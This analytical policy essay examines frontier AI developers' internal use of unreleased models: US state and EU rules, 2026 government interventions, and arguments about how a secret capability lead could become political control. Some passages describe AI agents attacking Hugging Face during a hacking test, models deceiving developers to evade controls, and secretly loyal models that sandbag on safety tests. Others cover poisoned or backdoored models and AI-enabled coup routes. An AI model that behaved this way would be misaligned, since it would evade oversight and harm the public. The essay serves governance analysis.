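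Other parts of SB 53 deal with internal use directly. Each large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

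The developer must summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" for California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Only officials who need the information may see the summary, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to it. The word "any" could be a loophole, since a company that assessed nothing in a quarter would have nothing to summarise, though it would probably be breaking its own framework.

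Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than the $1.75 million of computing, at customer prices, that one of OpenAI's heavier users among its researchers would use in a year. The penalty applies to a company that breaks its own published framework, so SB 53 makes the company's promises legally binding. But the company writes the framework itself, and Delaney and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor New York's law sets a minimum standard for it.

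SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so it does little to prevent exclusive control. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This leaves out a gradual build-up of commercial or political power and, read literally, a cyberattack that an executive personally directs. Hacking is a crime anyway, but criminal law doesn't require a company to report in advance on whether its executives could use a model for it.

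A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Most of the incidents on the list require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It is doubtful that the Hugging Face attack would qualify, because nobody is known to have been hurt, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and what its hacking test was designed to elicit.

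SB 53 is stronger on employees who report misconduct. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. Developers must share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but don't have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses. This exception partly fills a gap in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which has no special rule for reports about the CEO. An engineer outside the safety teams who sees an executive misuse a model has to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

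### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved a rewritten version in March 2026. The rewrite copies much of California's SB 53, including its definition of "deploy" and its duties on internal use. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the summaries of internal risk were added to match California's.

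New York's law is stricter in several respects. Developers that want a schedule other than quarterly need the agreement of their regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

A large developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, so the regulator will know which companies to watch. California's law doesn't ensure this. But the New York statement doesn't have to list the models that a company runs internally.

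New York's law is weaker in other ways. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections. The Act also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". It may not cover a model that staff use only in San Francisco, and it is unclear whether one employee working from Brooklyn would change that.

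### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules for them cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The May 2026 version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats whether these rules reach internal use as an open question, because the Act's scope refers to providers "placing on the market" a general-purpose model, and a company that keeps a model to itself may never do that.

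The argument that the Act covers internal use depends on the software around the model. Under Article 3(11), supplying an AI system "for own use" counts as putting it into service, and a developer that connects a model to its code and tools has arguably built such a system. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, then treats the model inside that system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would bring in most models that companies use internally for real work. The recital exempts some purely internal processes, but models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations.

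A developer could respond by citing the Act's research exemptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper accept that this covers a model trained to misbehave for a safety experiment, but not one that speeds up work on the next commercial product. Their distinction is sensible, although at an AI company the same experiment can easily serve both purposes.

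The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, refers to internal use more clearly than the Act does, but it binds only developers that sign it. It defines use to include "use of the model by the Signatory", and signatories must assess serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle". They must also guard against insider threats and tell the European AI Office, which regulates these models, how they have used a model to develop other models.

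Kwon and Casper doubt that the AI Office would learn much about a purely internal model. The detailed report is due when the company places the model on the market, so before then the office would mainly get a high-level description of the company's procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if the law treats an internal model as being on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

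Europe's penalties are much larger. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

### A model that stays inside for a year

Kwon and Casper compare these laws with a bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and find similar gaps in all of them. It is often unclear whether internal use triggers a duty. Assessments happen at set times or when the company considers a change important, but internal models change constantly. Regulators also depend on companies to tell them which internal models exist.

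The federal bill shows how the last problem can make a strong power ineffective. The bill would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would have to know which company to ask. Its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. A company could break the law for years with an unreleased model unless an employee reported it.

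To see how these gaps work together, suppose a large developer has staff in San Francisco, New York and Paris. On 1 January 2027 it gives them a new model, trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They use the model all year for AI research, and it is never released. The European column assumes that the AI Act applies and that the company has signed the code.

| Event | California | New York | European Union |
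|---|---|---|---|
| Staff get the model | Published framework must already cover internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Risk assessment and a safety framework |
| Use becomes "extensive" | Review of risks and safeguards, as the framework describes | The same | No separate duty |
| Each quarter | Confidential summary of any risk assessment | The same | No quarterly summary |
| The model gets new tools or more training | No separate report, unless the framework requires one | The same | New assessment if the company considers the change material |
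| Serious incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| No public release | No transparency report | No transparency report | Detailed report on the model: disputed |

Suppose that on 1 February the company lets the model start training runs on its own. California and New York might not hear of this until the end of March, eight weeks later, and perhaps not even then, because the company decides which changes are important and has to send only a summary. By December the two states would have received eight summaries between them, none of which had to include test results. The public might not know that the model existed, and if the European rules turned out not to apply, the AI Office might have received nothing about it.

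Delaney and colleagues designed a reporting scheme for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that would close some of these gaps. The scheme covers an internal model if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, which could be because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes its goals harder to check. This is a better test than computing power alone because it covers a helpful-only copy of a released model, even though the copy is no more capable.

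The developer must then argue that internal use of the model is acceptably safe. The argument covers the means, motive and opportunity that the model or a malicious insider would have to cause harm. If a change significantly undermines the argument, the regulator should get a full update within 14 days. A quarterly report covers small changes that add up. In the example, the regulator would hear about the new model by 15 January rather than the end of March, and about its power to start training runs by 15 February.

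The part on insiders would give regulators information missing from the public record, including roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access, how many can use versions with reduced safeguards, and whether the company logs everything they do. Delaney and colleagues want this part to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use the details to avoid detection.

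The scheme is only a recommendation, and the company would still judge whether its safety argument had failed. The scheme also measures risk relative to publicly available AI, so if rivals released more dangerous models, a developer's internal use would look safer even though its staff could do just as much harm as before. Delaney and colleagues concede that reporting cannot replace technical safeguards and helps only if regulators have the expertise to assess the reports.

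### Government limits on release in 2026

These laws deal mainly with reports, but the US government intervened more directly in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary national security review of the most advanced models. The review takes place before public release and lasts up to 30 days. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported on 26 June that the government had not yet fully worked out how the review would operate.

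According to press reports, the order does not restrict a developer's own use. It could even lengthen the developer's head start if the company delays release for the review while its staff keep using the model. At Anthropic's recent pace, 30 days of progress equals roughly half the average gap between its internal and public models. Finding a serious danger before release may justify that delay, but only the public would have to wait.

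The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved partners. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". About 20 customers had approval by 26 June. OpenAI agreed but objected to making such a process permanent, because it would keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

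Neither news report mentions any limit on OpenAI's own use of the model. The government was worried about the model's hacking ability and checked the customers one by one, but OpenAI continued its own hacking tests. One was running on 27 June, the day after the company announced the restricted release, and in July an OpenAI test led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents using GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

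The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was an export control that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic confirmed in a statement at the time that this included its own foreign employees. Of the government's three interventions in June, this order is the only one known to have restricted a developer's staff.

The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees because of their nationality, not because of anything they might do with the models. US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is probably why working at Anthropic did not exempt them. A Canadian safety researcher, for example, would have lost access. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers, but it presumably knew its employees' nationalities and could have let the Americans keep using the models. It is not publicly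 known whether it did. It is also unclear whether the order covered unreleased models in addition to the two it named.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry believed the order had a factual basis. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, told CNN that the government should be able to recall dangerous models, but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

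On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Press accounts do not make clear whether "internal controls" includes limits on what staff and executives do with unreleased models, or only the compliance procedures that any large company has.

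### The case against regulating internal use

Developers have real secrets to protect. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found informative because it feared the details would guide competitors. A government office holding such details about several companies would be an obvious target for spies, and a leak could spread dangerous methods as well as commercially valuable ones.

Kwon and Casper reply that other regulators already handle comparable secrets. American nuclear inspectors work on site and see live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed plans before they test a product on people. This is a good answer to the objection to confidential reports, which SB 53 already protects. It is less convincing for model weights, which the federal bill would let officials demand, because someone who stole the weights could run the model rather than only learn about it.

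Regulation could also slow research, including research on safety. If a company needed approval every time its staff used a new snapshot, it might find faults later or run fewer tests. Kwon and Casper accept that badly designed rules could discourage useful experiments. But they argue that developers already follow security and safety requirements when they release a model, and should follow the same ones when they use a comparable model internally.

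Taken literally, that would go too far, because evaluators need to turn off refusals and filters to find out what a model can do. It makes more sense for everyday work, so a law could exempt tests in a sealed environment and still cover the thousands of agents that write a company's code.

The hardest problem is separating research from use. An employee might use a model to fix a bug in the morning and to generate training data for its successor in the afternoon. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. But regulators would have to trust the company's description of what the model does. The duties could instead begin once a model has used a certain amount of computing power. That is easier to check, but it might cover a harmless model that sorts millions of documents and miss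 a dangerous one that answers a few questions about pathogens.

These difficulties are a reason to define the boundary carefully, but neither California's law nor New York's defines "extensively." Each company can therefore decide for itself when its staff use a model extensively enough to require a review.

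## How internal-only capability could turn into control

California and New York let a developer keep its best model to itself for as long as it likes. Two reports from April 2025 explain how such a company, or a few people inside it, might use that advantage to gain political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* is the more detailed of the two and comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might cope with advanced AI. The other report, by Stix and colleagues, makes a similar argument and draws on Forethought's for much of its account of a coup.

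The argument has five steps. First, a company has a model that nobody else has. Second, it uses that model to build the next one faster, which widens its lead. Third, it uses that lead in hacking, persuasion, strategy or business. Fourth, because AI does the work, the company's leaders need less cooperation from other people. Fifth, outsiders don't step in because they can't see any of this.

Both reports are about AI much stronger than today's. Forethought assumes systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, military planning and weapons design, and that can run robots in place of soldiers. Evidence from 2026 is therefore a fairly good test of the early steps, but a much weaker test of the later ones.

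### Why a company might keep its best model

The argument depends on a company gaining more from using its best model than from selling it. Stix and colleagues think this becomes likely once AI can do the work of AI researchers, who are a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff. A company that could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might find its sales revenue trivial by comparison. Selling the model would also help competitors make the same gain. Delaney and Acharya (2025) make the same point in *The Hidden AI Frontier* and give the early example of a coding assistant for Google's engineers, which was trained on the company's private data and unavailable to anyone outside it.

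But developers need money. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027, and data centres cost far more. A company that stopped selling its models would have to persuade investors to cover these costs for years. Some investors might agree to this. Safe Superintelligence has raised money even though it describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab with a single product and will probably keep its earlier models to itself.

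Withholding a model can also be a commercial mistake. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic gained no control from its head start, and OpenAI won the public's attention. But the models of 2022 could not do much AI research, so a secret lead was less valuable then than it would be now.

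Companies will probably keep selling models because they need revenue, but they don't have to sell their best one. A developer can sell its previous model and use the new one itself, or sell a model but forbid the use that matters most to rivals. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research.

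### When a lead compounds

Stix and colleagues illustrate the second step with a hypothetical in which better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, and a company's internal model raises this to nine times. The company then makes a year's progress in six months. This doubles the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains. Stix and colleagues call it a tripling, but that would require a 27-fold gain in a year. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is close to this example, although METR measured what the models can do rather than the efficiency of training.

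Forethought looks further ahead, to a time when AI does all the research. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would then deliver in four months what would take three years at the recent pace. At that speed, a company with a four-month lead would have models three years better than its rival's, a gap Forethought compares to the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

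A simple model shows when a lead grows. Two developers, Leader and Rival, measure their progress in standard months. One standard month is the improvement that Rival makes in a month at its starting speed. Leader starts three standard months ahead. Each developer's speed depends on the model its researchers use:

v = 1 + x / 12

Here v is the number of standard months of progress per calendar month, and x is how many standard months the model in use is ahead of Rival's first model. Rival starts at v = 1 and Leader at v = 1.25. A model 12 standard months ahead of Rival's first would give v = 2.

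If each developer uses only its own model, Leader's extra speed always equals a twelfth of its lead. The lead therefore grows by about 8 per cent a month, like a debt with compound interest. Rival may also learn from Leader's papers, products and former staff. If this closes a share c of the gap each month, the lead after t months is:

G = 3 × e^((1/12 − c)t)

The lead compounds if Rival copies less than about 8 per cent of the gap each month and shrinks if it copies more. The table gives the lead in standard months under different assumptions. Rival copies nothing unless otherwise stated.

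| Assumption | Start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses only its own model | 3 | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| Rival can use Leader's newest model at once | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rival can use Leader's models after two months | 3 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
| Each uses its own model, and Rival copies 10 per cent of the gap a month | 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Each uses its own model, but neither can exceed a speed of 2 | 3 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

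When each developer uses only its own model, Leader is 22 standard months ahead after two years, but Rival still reaches each capability level 2.7 calendar months after Leader, as it did at the start. Both companies follow the same accelerating path, so the gap in capability can grow very large while the delay stays the same.

Releasing a model makes a large difference only if it happens quickly. If Rival's researchers can use Leader's newest model immediately, the lead stays at three standard months. If they have to wait two months, the lead grows almost as much as if Leader had released nothing, because a two-month-old model is soon far out of date. Brinton calculates that Anthropic's average lead over its own public models is also about two months.

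These speeds are invented, and the model assumes that the two companies are otherwise equal. Forethought lists ways a leader could prolong its lead, including buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their training runs. Rival could also overtake Leader if it started with more computing power or had a better idea.

### Work that AI cannot speed up

Research also needs experiments, and a cleverer model can't always make an experiment finish sooner. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

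S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, as Charnock and colleagues note, and about twelvefold from the company's best internal model by the autumn. If the twelvefold figure is right for the work that AI speeds up, and AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, then f, the share of work that AI speeds up, is about 55 per cent. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the overall pace would be only 2.2 times the original.

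Both inputs are shaky, since the twelvefold figure comes from staff polls and AI is probably not the only reason for Anthropic's faster pace. But by the formula, AI would have to take over at least 89 per cent of the work to reach Davidson's ninefold pace, even if it did that work instantly. The share of work AI does can rise as models improve, and METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year.

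A bottleneck also doesn't narrow the gap by itself. In the model with a speed limit, Leader's advantage over Rival stops growing at 5.4 standard months but never shrinks. If Rival could then close 10 per cent of the remaining gap each month by copying, it would halve the gap in about seven months.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The best evidence against a lasting lead is how quickly other developers have caught up. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Forethought had expected groups with less money to need one or two years to match a frontier model. It reasoned that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, so a training run that costs $1 billion would cost about $110 million two years later. Open-weight developers have caught up faster than that,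 though the comparison is imperfect because some of them are well funded.

Forethought also expected the number of frontier developers to shrink, because the cost of a leading model was rising 2.5-fold a year and the US government might merge the main projects into one. It acknowledged an opposite trend, with more than 20 groups having trained unusually expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. No merger has happened since, and several companies still compete at the frontier.

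However, a comparison of public models can give the wrong lead. If two developers improve steadily, the real lead of company A over company B is:

real lead = public lead + A's release lag − B's release lag

Comparing public models can show the wrong company in the lead when companies wait different lengths of time before release. Suppose company A's public models are a month behind company B's, but A's staff get models four months before the public and B's staff get them one month before. A is then two months ahead. If both companies wait equally long, comparing their public models gives the correct gap. Open-weight models are also further behind the frontier than Epoch AI's figure suggests, because Epoch compares them with closed models that are already public. Adding Anthropic's average internal lead of about two months would make the lag roughly six months, though the two figures come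 from different indexes.

A six-month lead is probably short at today's pace of progress, but at Davidson's ninefold pace it would be equal to four and a half years of today's progress. What the leader can do in those months therefore matters as much as whether rivals follow "within months".

Theft could end a lead much faster. Delaney and Acharya mention a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Delaney and Acharya add that a foreign state trying to reach the frontier would need to steal the internal models, because the public ones are already months old. Theft is a poor safeguard, though, because a state that stole such a model would have the same reasons to keep it secret.

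The leading companies might also all have unreleased models of similar strength. None of them would have exclusive control, since each could understand what the others' models can do and perhaps defend against them. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be considerably more dangerous, because nobody else would know enough to audit it and the government would depend on it for all its advanced AI. But Forethought still sees a serious risk with several equal companies, because the rest of society would be behind all of them. An executive who wanted political power would mostly face opponents without such models, and rival companies might not notice or might have no reason to intervene.

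### Hacking, persuasion and business

Hacking is the use in the third step with the strongest evidence, which includes the flaws that Mythos Preview found and the attack on Hugging Face. A company with such a model could presumably do a lot of damage if it tried.

Yet Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it within days. A company that is ahead in hacking can also help others defend themselves if it shares that capability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the makers of critical software first, and Delaney and Acharya recommend using the delay before public release this way, as an "adaptation buffer". Attackers can't use a flaw once the software's owners have fixed it. Forethought's scenario requires an attacker to break into many military systems at once, and Forethought accepts that today's systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for this to produce a coup.

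The evidence on persuasion and political strategy is much thinner. Forethought imagines AI that wins landslide elections for its owner's candidates and advises on which deals and alliances to make. But it admits that AI's advantage over people in these areas is unclear, and politics seems to limit what good advice can achieve. Elections happen on fixed dates, opponents respond, and a brilliant plan may depend on a senator who dislikes the person behind it. Executives already consult AI, but that is far short of using a secret model to take over a country. Stix and colleagues quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying of his new routine, "I think with AI and work with my colleagues".

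In business, Stix and colleagues suggest that a few AI companies could outcompete firms run by people in almost any industry they chose to enter. AI workers don't sleep, and a company can run as many copies of them as its computing power allows. But a developer making medicines or aircraft would still need licences, factories and customers, and would have to obtain them in public. Its lead would be more useful in finance or software, where it would need fewer of these.

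Stix and colleagues also describe how a company could gain power without planning to. A government that relied on one company's AI for intelligence or military operations would find it hard to refuse that company anything. This seems more plausible than a deliberate plot, because each step would be an ordinary purchase. But the company would have to supply its AI to the government, so the danger would come from dependence at least as much as from secrecy.

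### Fewer helpers and fewer witnesses

Anyone who seizes power needs help from other people, who can refuse. Forethought's central claim is that advanced AI would remove this check. AI workers could all be loyal to one person, and Forethought calculates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of them, if they used computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

A plan that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a plan has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one person does so is about 87 per cent with 100 people and about 10 per cent with five. These figures are illustrative, and five people who know each other well might be even less likely to talk.

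AI already does much of the work at AI developers, but agents still need people to choose their tasks and check the results, and some may refuse, as some did at Hugging Face. An executive would also have to get past the company's patchy controls on insiders.

Forethought also warns of "secret loyalties". A chief executive could tell AI researchers to train the next model so that it secretly serves him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Forethought concedes that this would be very difficult now, because it would take a lot of technical work, other staff would probably notice, and the deception researchers have trained into models so far is crude. The danger would grow as AI replaced the staff who might notice.

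The fifth step is that outsiders would not see this happening. Stix and colleagues point out that a company improving its models through better software alone would need no new data centres, so people who watch for purchases of chips and electricity would miss the improvement. Forethought adds that a leader with a secretly loyal model could tell it to do badly on safety tests, so even evaluators with access would underestimate the model.

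Outsiders do have some sources of information. Employees talk to journalists, and companies like to advertise what their unreleased models can do, as OpenAI did with mathematics. A company that moved much of its computing power from customers to research might have to raise prices or tighten usage limits, which customers would notice. Charnock and colleagues think a large shift would suggest that AI was taking over research, but they acknowledge that publicizing the shift could push competitors to do the same.

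All of this works better for detecting large changes in how a company uses its chips than for detecting use by a small group. Customers might notice if a company diverted half its chips to research, but they would have no way to notice if its chief executive used a fraction of 1 per cent for a personal project.

### Law, money and force

Even a company with a large and secret lead would have to deal with the state. Anthropic had some of the most capable models in the world in June 2026, and it still obeyed the US government's order to restrict them. A government can also freeze bank accounts, arrest executives and cut the power to a data centre, but only if it knows that something is wrong, which is why secrecy matters so much to the argument.

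Forethought's answer is that AI could eventually provide the force as well. It describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

- a leader could get the armed forces to adopt systems that obey that leader personally
- a developer could build secret loyalties into military systems
- someone with a large advantage in hacking could take over systems that the armed forces already use
- a small group could secretly build its own robots and drones

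All but the last require armed forces to have handed much of their fighting to machines, and the last requires factories that nobody inspects. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be as well. Automation would weaken that protection only where machines had replaced the soldiers. The attacker might not need to control every machine, since small forces have carried out successful coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

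Keeping a model secret can also make it harder to use for gaining power. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that an AI would need to be more capable to take over the world from inside a company than after a public release. This point is about an AI acting for itself, but much the same should apply to an executive, because a model that runs only on the company's own servers has no direct control over banks, ministries or weapons. A secretly loyal model could combine secrecy with wide use, since everyone would use it while it fully served only one person. In that case, public access to the model would not reveal the danger and might increase it.

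The objection that a coup requires legal authority, money and force applies more strongly to a chief executive than to a president, who already has legal authority and commands the armed forces. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and expects that they could demand access to a company's best models on national security grounds. A president could use an unreleased model to find weaknesses in the constitution or replace reluctant officials.

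## When a growing gap is a warning sign

Anyone who wanted to use an unreleased model to gain political power would first need to have one. A growing gap between internal and public models might therefore be an early warning to the public of such an attempt.

A good leading indicator changes before the outcome does, is observable in time, and rarely changes for other reasons. Building permits, for example, are a good leading indicator of new housing because builders apply for them months before finishing a house, governments publish the numbers, and few people pay for a permit without meaning to build.

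The capability gap is a good warning sign only in its timing. Outsiders can rarely observe it, since METR has charted the scores of unreleased models at just one company, and it often grows for reasons unrelated to control.

### Other reasons for a gap to grow

The gap may be growing because the developer is testing for longer. Delaney and Acharya approve of the months that models spend inside a company before release, and a more capable model gives testers more to check. The company can support this explanation by publishing what it tested and found.

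A government may have ordered or requested a delay, as happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. This explanation is usually the easiest to confirm because the government's action leaves a public record.

The company may also lack the computing power to serve a large new model to millions of customers, even if it has enough for a few thousand staff. Outsiders would then expect a high price, a waiting list or tight usage limits rather than no release.

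Some models aren't good enough to sell. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 but dropped it in September, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

Secrecy from rivals is harder to distinguish from a bid for control. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. Delaney and Acharya reported that this model would stay unreleased for months. Rivals can use a public model for their own research or train their models on its answers (distillation). AI Futures Notes considers this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, because it brings more dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leader's advantage. A developer could therefore withhold a model to stay ahead and sincerely regard that as a safety measure.

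A developer might keep the gap wide on purpose to protect the public. AI Futures Notes considers a strategy in which companies never release a frontier model, so that defenders stay as far ahead of attackers as possible. This strategy would be expensive and require a lot of discipline, and a sudden release later could catch society unprepared. To outsiders, a company following it would look much like one that wanted control.

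Finally, faster progress widens the gap even if the company releases its models as promptly as before, because the gap is the pace of progress multiplied by the delay before release.

### Whether the reason also applies to staff

An outsider can narrow down these explanations by checking whether each hazard the developer cites for restricting external access also applies to its own staff.

| Hazard | Does it apply to staff? | Consistent treatment |
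|---|---|---|
| Strangers use the model for hacking | Less, because staff are fewer and vetted | Restrict outsiders; give an unfiltered version only to staff who do security work |
| Strangers use it to make biological weapons | Less, but few staff need this ability | Restrict outsiders and leave the filter on for most staff |
| Rivals train on the model's answers | Hardly at all | Restrict outsiders only |
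| Thieves steal the weights | As much or more | Secure the weights before anyone uses the model widely |
| Saboteurs corrupt the model | More, if it helps to build its successors | Check the model before staff rely on it |
| The developer loses control of the model | As much or more | Restrict or monitor staff's agents at least as closely as customers' |
| AI research moves too fast to manage safely | More, because the developer does the research | Slow internal research too |

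The table treats the two kinds of misuse differently because, as AI Futures Notes points out, refusals hinder defenders less in biology than in hacking.

The risk of someone stealing a model's weights is a poor reason to restrict only outsiders. Customers send questions and receive answers, but never get the weights. The weights are already on the company's servers while staff use the model, though a public launch may put copies on more servers and give thieves more targets.

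Sabotage is also mainly an internal problem. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output with as few as 100 poisoned examples in its training data. In 2024, other researchers built models that passed every safety test and misbehaved only under specific conditions. If a company used such a model to write code or training data for the next one, the model could pass the fault on to every later generation.

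The strongest reason to restrict staff is the risk of losing control of a model. AI Futures Notes argues that the model that automates a company's research will shape the goals of its successors, so a safety check just before public release may come too late. A misaligned model might still do more harm after release, but that doesn't justify exempting staff from the limits.

If a developer cites theft or loss of control as its reason for restricting a model but restricts only outsiders, it needs to explain why its staff are exempt. It may have a good explanation. Staff might be working in a sealed environment, or the company might need to watch the model do real work before it can correct the model's faults. AI Futures Notes accepts that internal use can help a developer judge whether a model is aligned, but would prefer that use to start with less consequential work than AI research.

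A company can also choose whichever reason for limiting outside access suits it best. Almost any powerful model could help hackers, so a developer could almost always cite that risk, which is a weak reason to restrict its own vetted staff. The test should therefore cover every serious hazard in the company's safety documents, not only the one in its press release.

### What else separates staged release from control

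How staff use an unreleased model shows whether the company is preparing it for release or already benefiting from it. Testing is preparation, but using the model for AI research can extend the company's lead, and using it in the business can give the company an advantage over its own customers. Research use is now so common among leading developers that it is weak evidence about any one of them. Secret use in an election campaign or to influence officials would be much stronger evidence, but much harder for outsiders to detect.

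A developer that intends to release a model can say what has to happen first, such as a filter reaching a certain success rate. Outsiders can then see whether the release follows. A condition like "when it is safe" is too vague, because the company can always claim that it isn't safe yet. It would be a bad sign if a company met its own condition and then replaced it with another.

The lag between internal use and release is better evidence of a company's choices than the gap in capability, because faster progress alone can widen the gap without lengthening the lag. One late launch proves little, so an observer should compare several models. The lag can also grow because each generation takes longer to test, though a company would find it harder to justify an extra year this way than an extra month.

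This depends on whether outsiders can verify what the company tells them. Verification is difficult partly because developers don't want to hand over their models and testers don't want to reveal their questions. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others that uses cryptography to keep the questions confidential. The partners tried it on a Flash Lite model rather than Google's flagship. The method could help outsiders check a score, but not who inside the company uses a model or for what.

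### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much such signs should change an observer's mind. In terms of odds, it is:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(signs | control) / P(signs | staged release)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the signs are if the company is heading for exclusive control than if it is only staging its releases. If both kinds of company would show the signs equally often, the ratio is 1 and the observer has learned nothing about which kind this company is.

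Every number in this example is invented. Suppose an observer starts with a 2 per cent probability that a company is heading for exclusive control, or odds of 1 to 49. The observer then sees a wider gap, a longer lag and more staff use of unreleased models. Each sign has an 80 per cent chance of appearing at a company heading for control and a 40 per cent chance at one that is staging its releases, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8, which raises the odds to 8 to 49 and the probability to 14 per cent.

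That calculation counts much of the same evidence three times. If a filter takes longer to build than expected, that one delay makes the public wait longer, widens the gap, and gives staff more time with an unreleased model. The correct ratio uses the chance of seeing all three signs together, say 75 per cent for a company heading for control and 35 per cent for one staging its releases. The ratio is then only about 2.1, and the probability rises from 2 to 4 per cent.

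What the company does next is more informative. Suppose that, among companies that show all three signs, 30 per cent of those heading for control meet a stated release condition but still withhold the model, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Another 20 per cent of those heading for control meet the condition and release the model, compared with 80 per cent of the others. The rest set no condition or have not yet met it.

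| Evidence | Chance if heading for control | Chance if staging releases | Probability of control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three signs, wrongly treated as independent | 51% | 6% | 14% |
| Three signs, treated together | 75% | 35% | 4% |
| Three signs, and the company withholds the model after meeting its condition | 22.5% | 0.7% | 40% |
| Three signs, and the company releases the model after meeting its condition | 15% | 28% | 1% |

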